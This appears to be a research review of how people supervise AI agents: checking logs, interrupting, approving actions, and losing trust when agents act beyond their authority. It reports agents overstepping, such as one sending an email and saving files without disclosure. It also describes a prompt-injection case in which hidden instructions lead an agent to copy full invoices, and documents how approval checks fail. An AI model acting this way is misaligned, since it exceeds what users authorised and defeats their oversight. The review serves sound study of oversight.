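The most encouraging result comes from Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*. They turned coding agents' logs into diagrams that users could explore, and asked 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about what the agents had done and what mistakes they had made. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the original logs, and the diagrams took them less than half as long. This shows that a better format can help people understand a record. But each question told participants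 what to look for, whereas the traveller has no question directing her to the date her agent entered. Yan and colleagues didn't measure participants' confidence.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, then with linked requirements (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% and 54% of wrong answers caught | 4.17 and 4.60 out of 7 |
| Answer, links and log, then with live evidence pages (Zhang and colleagues) | 61% and 68% of wrong answers corrected | 4.82 and 6.05 out of 7 |
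| Assertion alone, then with an incomplete explanation (Kaufman and colleagues) | 63% and 54% of all judgements correct | 3.99 and 4.25 out of 5 |
| Original log, then diagram (Yan and colleagues) | 76% and 95% of questions correct | Not measured |

None of these experiments tested screenshots on their own. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study tended to prefer screenshots to text, and screenshots provide evidence that the agent didn't write. But when there were several screenshots, people skipped some of them. Other people checked that a screenshot matched the agent's description. The two will match even when the agent is on the wrong page, as long as it describes that page accurately.

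Preference is also a poor guide to what works. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the full record as their least favorite display on average, but thought it would be the most useful for checking. In the third study, people using the same kind of record missed 11 of 24 errors.

People can sometimes judge their own knowledge well. In *TraceMind* (2026), 62 people produced content with a language model and were then tested on what they had taken in. Their accuracy rose from 10% at the lowest level of confidence to 92% at the highest. But remembering a page is different from knowing that it is correct, so the traveller may be right that she read the booking record carefully and still be wrong about the booking.

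### Checking in everyday use

People in these experiments knew that their job was to judge the work, and people may check less in ordinary use. Of 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, but people who think of themselves as careful may also underreport their mistakes.

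*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found similar habits among scientists. Just over half of their accounts of using AI-written code mentioned running it, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Running code catches crashes, but it can miss errors that don't stop the program, such as ignoring refunds.

A traveller with two minutes to check an agent's booking would probably do better to list the few mistakes that would ruin her trip, such as a wrong date or a non-refundable fare, and check for those on the airline's website than to read the agent's record from the top. The coding experiment supports this, since most people who tested a specific risk found the error. However, refunds in a Python function are easier to test than a flight connection in Madrid.

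## When do people step in while an agent is working?

People step in when they see an agent make a mistake, ignore a preference or get stuck, and sometimes to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. They don't do it often; in field data on coding agents, users interrupt between one turn in 20 and one in 11. These rates are hard to interpret because people who trust an agent for good reasons and people who have stopped watching it both leave it alone.

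### Watching an agent work

A traveller who watches her agent book a flight can catch a wrong date before the agent pays. She will usually see a split window, with the web page on one side as the agent clicks and types, and a text description of its actions on the other. If she dislikes what she sees, she can pause the agent, or take over for a few steps and then let it continue.

The agents in one study of web tasks took about 13 seconds per step. If the traveller's agent needs three steps to get from the date field to the payment, she has about 40 seconds to notice that it entered "August". That is plenty of time if she is watching, but not if she is answering an email.

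Some mistakes leave people less time to step in. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that chose the right colour in a colour-matching game but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. By then the colours had moved, so monitoring software cancelled the click, which would have hit the wrong one. A human supervisor would have had to spot the change within the same few seconds, while the agent's stated plan still looked sensible.

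Waiting for an agent to finish is also a problem. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and eleven said they switched to other work while it ran, so most did both. One caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. Another said they missed the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it. A third couldn't follow what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." That person may well leave the agent alone without any evidence that it is reliable.

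Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and tested it with 16 people. Participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own requests, but reported a higher mental workload.

### Why people take over

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of live interventions. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent in their browser, producing 400 task records. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it was about to take, and people could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time.

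Software logged every action and whether the person or the agent had taken it. Guo and colleagues counted an unbroken run of human actions as one intervention, however many clicks it contained. By that definition, someone who paused the agent, looked around and let it carry on hadn't intervened. On the shared tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, and on their own tasks 0.9 of 7.0. (The paper's text gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply about 500.)

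The researchers worked out people's reasons from comments they made after the tasks:

- The agent had made an error, such as clicking the wrong item or choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Sometimes it was repeating the same useless action.
- The agent was doing something the person didn't want. It might have ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100, or the person might not have stated one. Some participants asked for toothpaste and realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing.
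- The page was too difficult for the agent, for example because it had awkward drop-down menus or a test to keep out bots.
- The person wanted to prevent a mistake, especially one that couldn't be undone or that the agent had made on an earlier attempt.

Only the first and last of these reasons clearly involve doubts about the agent's competence. The toothpaste buyers had given an incomplete instruction, and a human assistant might have picked the same tube. Guo and colleagues don't give the share of interventions for each reason, so it isn't clear how many reflect distrust.

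They also sorted participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm, set to find four groups, produced these:

| Group | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely intervened and let the agent finish most tasks |
| Hands-on | Intervened often, usually late, and alternated with the agent |
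| Collaborative | Intervened earlier and briefly, then gave control back |
| Takeover | Intervened seldom and late, then usually finished the task themselves |

With 20 people, the groups average five members each, so they are better treated as descriptions than as established types. The takeover group may also be less reluctant to give back control than it looks, because someone who steps in at the last step, perhaps to press the payment button herself, has no work left to hand back to the agent.

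Participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. If they left out attempts that went badly, the records understate how often people had to step in. Supervising also used up much of the time the agent might have saved, as participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7 to the statement that they finished faster than they would have alone.

### Predicting the next intervention

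If software could predict when a person will step in, an agent could ask at those moments and keep working the rest of the time. Guo and colleagues trained language models on most of their records and tested them on 251 agent steps, including 37 where people had intervened. They left out the hands-off group because it gave the models nothing to predict.

The paper's best model correctly predicted whether a person would intervene at 85.3% of the steps. A program that always predicts "no intervention" would get exactly the same score, because interventions are rare. The model identified eight of the 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is a gain in percentage points over the same models before training, which were right less than a quarter of the time.

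Identifying more interventions meant interrupting far more often. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, identified 21 of the 37 interventions but would have stopped to ask at about 95 of the 251 steps.

Even so, people seemed to like an agent that asked at the predicted moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the ordinary version. But 12 of the 16 were new recruits, and nobody was randomly assigned to a version, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gain.

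### Avoiding traps without seeing them

Some websites are designed to mislead, with boxes already ticked or extra items slipped into the cart. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one such trap. Twenty-two people, who didn't know the study was about manipulation, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others.

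Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to be caught by the trap in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their figures show this in only ten. Supervised results were worse in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the trap either way. Each percentage is also based on roughly a dozen people or fewer, so a change from 91% to 100% represents one person.

The agent deserves some of the credit. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 traps by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 traps at least 91% of the time. The remaining five give a better idea of what the supervisors contributed:

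| Trap | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better in four of these five tasks, but they seem to have noticed less. When they supervised, they reported no awareness of manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The gap is small, and the agent may have avoided some of the manipulation before anyone could see it. But participants also described looking only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised on returning to the website that they might be too small.

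Eight participants said they kept switching between the agent's text and the web page, which often made them miss the agent's actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some were frustrated that it picked one of several reasonable products without asking them. The evidence of a heavier mental load and a loss of control comes from these interview comments, which don't measure the size of either effect.

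People could avoid a trap without noticing it, so results could improve even as awareness declined. Supervisors often stopped the task at the first thing that surprised them, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Suppose 100 people come across a box that is already ticked. When they work alone, 40 notice it and untick it. When they supervise an agent, only 25 notice the box, but another 40 stop the task because the agent has skipped the terms. In total, 65 people avoid the trap instead of 40, even though fewer of them noticed it.

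This kind of protection is fragile. If the next version of the agent scrolls to the bottom of the terms, those 40 people will have no reason to stop it and will accept the ticked box. Stopping also has a drawback outside the laboratory, because a traveller who abandons a booking whenever something looks odd will avoid many traps but will still need a flight.

The experiment made stopping unusually easy. Supervisors watched recordings, so they didn't have to keep up with a live agent. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed with the agent, but they couldn't take over and correct a single step, as Guo's participants could. People supervising their own purchases might be slower to abandon them.

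### Doing it by hand

Tang's participants said they would gladly leave form-filling to an agent but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow that kind of rule in practice. They gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a website management system, such as looking up a user, writing a post or deleting one. One group of 23 had only the ordinary menus and forms. A second group of 25 could also ask a chat assistant to carry out any task, and the researchers told a third group of 25 to use the assistant as much as possible.

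For each task, the students could use the assistant or do the work themselves. If they had been wary of letting it do something destructive, they would probably have done the deletions themselves. But they sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, 0.39 per lookup, 0.35 per new item and 0.25 per edit, and the differences could be due to chance. These low averages also suggest that the students did most tasks by hand, although the assistant was always available.

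Use of the assistant varied much more between individuals than between tasks. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation, and some students hardly used the assistant even when the researchers had told them to. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines might explain the differences between people, but they didn't measure trust. Differences in how much the students liked typing requests could explain them equally well.

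The assistant didn't save time either. Tasks took an average of 48 seconds for people who had only the menus, 52 for those free to choose and 47 for those told to rely on the assistant, differences that were not statistically significant. It did reduce clicks, from about 10 per task to between 6 and 8. Because the assistant helped so little, doing a task by hand was little evidence of distrust.

This result doesn't show that people are indifferent to risk, because the researchers had asked for the deletions and the students had no posts of their own to lose. Counting messages is also a crude measure, since a careful request and a careless one count the same. People may delegate risky actions just as often as safe ones but word the requests more carefully or check the results afterwards.

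### Interruptions in everyday work

The largest body of field data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

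Experienced users were also more willing to let the agent work without asking. By default, Claude Code requests approval for each action, but users can switch this off. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

These trends fit together if people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every action can correct the agent by rejecting one, so she seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt instead. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, which is plausible, but it mentions other possibilities. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who didn't give up on the agent earlier, and they may have supervised it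 differently from the start.

A fair number of interruptions have little to do with distrust. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code.

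*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions that used Claude Code, people interrupted 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over the months of the study. That is still compatible with Anthropic's finding, because each person's rate can rise while the average stays stable if new users keep arriving.

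The two sources disagree more about how often the agent stops to ask. According to Anthropic, when the work is at its most complex, Claude Code's pauses to ask a question outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. They seem to have counted only uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent asked in ordinary text. The programmers they studied are also early adopters, who may give clearer instructions.

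In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in the same data, the agent had just finished its plan and was about to carry it out. This step makes up only 0.1% of the agent's actions overall. It is a sensible moment to step in, since the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

Most corrections come later, however. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted. Interruptions alone therefore understate how often these programmers were dissatisfied. Waiting is often reasonable for code, because a programmer can discard a bad change before using it. But an agent that books travel may have already bought the ticket by the time the user checks its work.

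### What a low intervention rate means

An intervention rate counts how often people step in, but not how often they should have. Suppose two people each watch an agent take 100 steps:

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed correcting | 5 | 20 |
| Steps the user corrected | 4 | 3 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1 | 2 |
| Intervention rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of needed corrections made | 80% | 15% |

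A log of interventions can look the same for a user who catches most of a good agent's mistakes and a user who misses nearly all of a poor agent's mistakes.

The intervention rate can also be low because the agent asks for help. If the traveller's agent stops to ask whether 8/6 means 8 June or 6 August, she answers, and the log shows no intervention. With a less careful agent, she would have had to interrupt. Researchers should therefore count an agent's questions, and the answers that change its course, alongside interruptions. They should also count requests for approval that people refuse and corrections they make after the work is finished.

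Researchers could detect inattention by recording whether the agent's window was visible and where people were looking. But an inattentive user's trust can still be warranted if the agent rarely fails and its mistakes are easy to undo. Tang's participants also showed that looking at the screen doesn't prove someone is supervising well.

Warranted trust differs from neglect in how often the agent makes mistakes that matter and what happens to those mistakes. Anthropic's data on its own staff offers some evidence of this kind. Between August and December 2025, their interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of warranted trust than a drop in interventions alone would be. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the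 intervention figures cover all sessions.

A more direct test would be to plant mistakes in an agent's work, such as a wrong date in a practice booking that charges nobody. Researchers could record whether each person stepped in before the payment and how long it took, then ask those who didn't whether they had missed the date or had seen it and expected to fix it later. They could also randomly give some people a version of the agent that asks about ambiguous dates, to measure how many interventions its questions make unnecessary. The planted mistakes would have to be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every booking will watch more closely than they would at home.

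## Does approving actions in advance restore the decision checkpoint?

Approving actions in advance restores the decision checkpoint only for the actions an agent asks about, and only if people still read its requests. An agent that asks first resembles an adviser because its user can refuse before anything happens. But the user may see less information than someone taking advice, and may have already approved fifty similar requests that day.

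### Four ways to ask

Suppose the traveller's agent has read 8/6 as 6 August and shows her a plan: search for morning flights from Dublin to Lisbon on the requested date, pick the cheapest and pay with the saved card. She finds nothing wrong with it and approves, and the agent buys the August ticket. Her approval couldn't prevent the mistake, because the plan didn't include the month.

What she can catch depends on when the agent asks:

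| What she approves | What she can judge | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Whether the agent understood the task and included the necessary steps | Which flight it will pick, and what it will do if a step fails |
| Each action | Whether the next click or entry looks right | What the actions add up to |
| Only consequential actions | The date, price and fare conditions, if the request includes them | What the agent did without asking because it considered the action minor |
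| Anything she doesn't veto in time | The purchase, if she sees the notice before the deadline | Anything she has no time to check |

An approval request just before payment comes closest to advice, because the user is deciding on a specific flight at a specific price. The user hasn't seen the flights that the agent ruled out, but the same is true when an app recommends a flight.

### Approving plans and steps

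*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested approval of both plans and individual actions in one experiment. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action.

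Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while others had to accept it as written. During execution, some approved each action, and could give feedback or specify a different one, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. This produced four groups of about 60 people:

| Measure | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
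| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Trust matched the plan's quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust matched the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

(The last row leaves out tasks where participants had made the plan worse.)

Involvement made little difference overall. The differences in correct results could be due to chance, and the groups gave similar answers to a trust questionnaire. Editing slightly lowered the plans' average quality, mainly because people spoiled plans that were already correct. The agent set the alarms correctly for 95% of participants with no involvement but only 75% of those who could edit the plan but not the actions. People who were more involved also reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

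The trip to Japan shows why approving a plan isn't enough. The plan was correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People couldn't catch this mistake by reading the plan because the agent hadn't made it yet. When participants weren't involved, 6% got a correct result. Editing only the plan didn't help (3%), and approving each action raised the share to only 23%.

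The agent had a top-rated plan in 717 cases and still got the result wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the month of a flight.

### Why a flawed plan looks fine

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one. Among participants who couldn't edit this plan, between 80% and 89% trusted it to produce a correct result, and it never did. Of those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got a correct result, although a tutorial had explained the limit of one action per step.

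Comparing the plan with the request, the obvious way to check it, wouldn't have revealed the flaw, because the plan included both transactions. To spot it, participants needed to know how the agent would turn the text into actions. He and colleagues also point out that language models write clear, logically structured plans that cover most of what the user asked for. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". An omission can be even harder to notice, because the reader has to think of the missing step herself. For example, a plan for the Lisbon trip that leaves out checking the refund conditions reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

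However, participants may have judged plans better than the 50% in the table suggests. *Plan-Then-Execute* counts trust in a plan as mistaken whenever experts rated the plan below 5. The credit card plan was rated 3, yet the agent paid the bill correctly for 78% of participants who had no involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. The same measure counts trust in the Japan plan as correct, though the trip nearly always went wrong.

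### When people want an agent to pause

People seem to want approval requests at a few important moments. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Apple, asked 20 employees of a large technology company to rent a holiday home or shop online with a web agent. The agent was actually a researcher in another room. It completed some tasks correctly, but in others it got stuck, chose the wrong option, or prepared to spend money or contact someone.

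Participants wanted the agent to pause before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel, and before contacting another person. One found it "a bit scary" that the agent was about to start a voice call. The amount of money also mattered. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but might hesitate over larger sums. Another wanted to hear nothing from the agent until it was ready for the final click.

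Some participants wanted the agent to pause for reasons that had little to do with the stakes. When several products had the same name, some wanted the agent to ask which one they meant, especially if they were still exploring. Others preferred a sensible guess when the stakes were low. One participant wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card because they had never done it before, even though the task was low-stakes. An agent that asks only about expensive or irreversible actions would not pause when these participants wanted it to.

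Some participants always wanted to see a plan, while others wanted one only for long, complex or unfamiliar tasks. But participants did want to know when the agent departed from a plan they had approved. If the traveller approves a plan for a morning flight and the agent finds none left, she hasn't agreed to fly the night before and pay for a hotel.

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, reports a similar wish for confirmation before important or hard-to-undo actions. Both findings are stated preferences, though, and neither group had to answer such requests all day.

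### How often people say yes

In practice, people approve nearly all of the individual actions an agent asks to take. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject only 3% of the coding agent's requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The 39% figure also doesn't show that people are good at finding flaws in plans, since they may reject a plan because reading it made them realise they want something else.

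An experiment in the same article is better evidence of routine acceptance. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people get used to saying yes. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they might be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about manual approval, because it was replacing manual approval as the default with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

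Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's figures from February 2026 showed that experienced users approve actions in advance more often. Anthropic notes that approving each action individually was the default at the time, so part of the difference may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Growing trust in the agent and fatigue are other possible reasons.

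For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired of answering. If the traveller has approved 30 searches in a row, an agent shouldn't conclude that she would let it buy something.

Automatic approval can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and computer files and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

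### What a request leaves out

Even an attentive person can approve something harmful if the request doesn't show what the action will do. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the same 290 reports. For example, a request to run a script may include only the script's name, not the code inside it.

A request can also be accurate but omit the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows how the agent made the file.

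They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
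| The same information, plus a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped people refuse harmful requests but made them take about twice as long to decide. The sentence on the combined effect may have helped further, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. In the invoice example, that sentence would tell the user that the attachment came from the full invoices. People would probably read less carefully in everyday use, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are harmful. At 33 seconds each, answering 100 requests would take 55 minutes.

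### How often an agent should ask

An agent that asks less often gives people more time for each request, but some software or person has to decide which actions need approval. The testers' results give a rough idea of how good that selection has to be. Suppose people stop 5% of dangerous commands when the agent asks about everything, and 17% of the ones it asks about when it asks rarely. People will then stop more dangerous commands when the agent asks rarely, as long as it asks about more than about 29% of them (5 ÷ 17).

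So asking rarely could be safer even if the agent failed to ask about most dangerous commands. But even if it asked about every dangerous command, people would still approve 83% of them, and any it didn't ask about would run without anyone having seen them. The calculation also assumes that the number of requests caused the drop from 17% to 5%, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

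Another experiment found no sign that people judge requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved these seven 40% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had to decide on only ten, including all seven. The difference in workload may not have mattered because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone.

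A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67%. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a person can decide she wants travel insurance once an agent suggests it. But they also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said an agent should never take. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

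For work that an agent can redo, checking partway through seems to help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) scheduled checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to redo work if an error is found late. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. An agent can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, however, so the traveller needs to check the date before the agent pays, even if checking makes the booking slower.

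A time-limited veto saves the traveller from having to reply, but it treats her silence as consent. People in the earlier space-capsule experiment checked carefully during a veto period, but they were sitting at a screen and checking was their task. One participant in the Apple study said an interrupt button is "definitely not enough" if nobody is watching. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but didn't test one. Limiting it to those actions makes sense because the traveller could still undo a purchase she didn't notice in time.

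### Which advice findings apply again

When an agent has to wait for its user's approval, several findings about advice become relevant again. The user's beliefs about the agent's competence can affect each decision, as they do with an adviser. She can also follow a wrong proposal, as some students did with the capsule's executing aid. Explanations and cognitive forcing can help before the agent acts instead of afterward. If she can edit the proposal, she may be more willing to use an imperfect agent, as the forecasters were when they could adjust a model's output.

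Research on how much weight people give to advice is less useful here. Those experiments found that people usually adjust their estimates too little in response to advice, while the permission data suggest that people accept an agent's requests too readily. The difference may arise because participants in advice experiments have already made their own estimates, whereas a person approving an agent's action may have no answer of her own. She may also be in the middle of something else, and saying yes is the quickest way to get back to it.

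A traveller who follows an app's recommendation will see the price again when she pays, but if an agent buys the ticket for her, the fare might rise from the €94 she approved to €140 before the agent reaches the payment page. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if the details change. Without that safeguard, the agent could use her approval of the €94 fare to buy the ticket for €140.

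## Why can an agent lose trust when its output is correct?

An agent can lose trust despite doing good work because its user also cares whether it had the right to take the action. The most direct evidence comes from one small study of students, who objected when their agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Experiments on betrayal suggest that people hold a self-interested choice against a human expert more than against an algorithm, but the experiments tested a simple trading formula, not a conversational agent.

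### Two questions about one email

Suppose the traveller's agent buys the right ticket to Lisbon and then emails one of her old colleagues there to say when she will be in town. The dates are correct and the email is friendly, but she hadn't wanted the colleague to know about the trip.

So she has to judge both whether the email was correct and whether sending it was within the agent's authorised scope. That scope is the set of actions a user has permitted, or would have permitted if asked, since nobody lists every action in advance. She never told the agent that it could open the airline's website, but she would have agreed to that if asked, whereas she would have refused to let it send the email.

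Mayer and colleagues described three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Pochampally and colleagues link ability to the quality of an agent's output, and integrity to whether the agent stays within the limits of its authority.

The match isn't perfect, because the agent may have emailed the colleague after misjudging what its user wanted, which is a lack of ability. If it had good reason to think she would object, its integrity would be in doubt. The difference matters because clearer instructions should prevent a misunderstanding but may not restrain an agent that disregards them. She sees only the sent email, so she can't tell which problem she has.

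### Twenty students and a professor

The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues were all computer science undergraduates. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They did five tasks with made-up documents and answered seven questions after each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are three of the averages:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
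|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email, although the difference from the schedule task was not statistically significant. The wish for approval was at least 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other task. Students also agreed with each other more about approval than about trust. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly people rank things, was 0.44 for approval and 0.20 for trust.

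OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the students. All 20 mentioned this when describing the most confusing or risky part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought it risky to let OpenClaw send an unchecked email but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. People feel it when an agent acts beyond what they would have authorised, even if it makes no mistake.

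The students' unanimous answer is less striking because they were asked for something confusing or risky. Fifteen of them had also listed security and unintended actions as concerns before they started.

The email was arguably within the agent's authorised scope, since the task was to write and send one. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought a person should review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". People can apparently authorise a kind of action without authorising every instance of it. For example, a traveller who tells an agent to book a flight has agreed to a purchase, but perhaps not to a 5 a.m. departure.

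In the schedule task, OpenClaw also saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. Yet average trust in that task was about the same as in the others. An undisclosed action may barely reduce trust if it is useful and easy to undo.

Afterwards, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw more capable than ordinary chatbots and 18 rated it riskier, so a single trust rating can't capture both opinions. None refused to use it in future, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

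### Was it the sending or the email?

The email was also OpenClaw's least successful work, so some of the lost trust may reflect mediocre writing. Most students thought the text was adequate or good, but the averages don't show whether the students who liked it best also trusted the agent less. The jump in students' desire for approval is more persuasive, because a slightly weaker email seems unlikely to explain all of it. Still, a weak email does give students a reason to want to read it before it is sent.

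The questionnaire had only one question about trust, which makes it harder to tell whether a student who answered 3 doubted OpenClaw's writing or its restraint. Several questions about each would have separated the two and made the scores depend less on how students understood the word "trust".

The tasks also differed in several ways at once. Nobody could unsend the email, another person received it, and it could affect a professor's opinion of the student. Pochampally and colleagues think these features matter more than the stakes, because trust was 3.80 in the file submission task, which they had designed to have the highest stakes. But in that task OpenClaw only gave advice. It identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything, so the contrast may just be another case of people trusting an AI less when it acts. The researchers accept that they can't say which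 feature was responsible, and claim only that high stakes were not enough to produce the reaction.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so some of the reaction may have been shock at discovering what the agent would do. The email went to a test account, and the researchers expect that real emails would provoke a stronger response, which is plausible but untested. They also acknowledge that the students were partly reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview, which other agents may not do.

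A better experiment would have everyone use an agent to send the same email, and separately vary whether the agent shows the text first and whether it waits for approval. The two could have different effects, since in the shopping experiment a preview removed the trust penalty even though the assistant went ahead without permission.

### Surprised pilots

Aviation researchers studied a similar problem decades before language-model agents existed. An aircraft's automation sometimes does something correct that the pilots didn't expect, which researchers call automation surprise. Woods and Sarter (1998) summarised the problem in a report for NASA that drew on their own research, incident reports and accident investigations.

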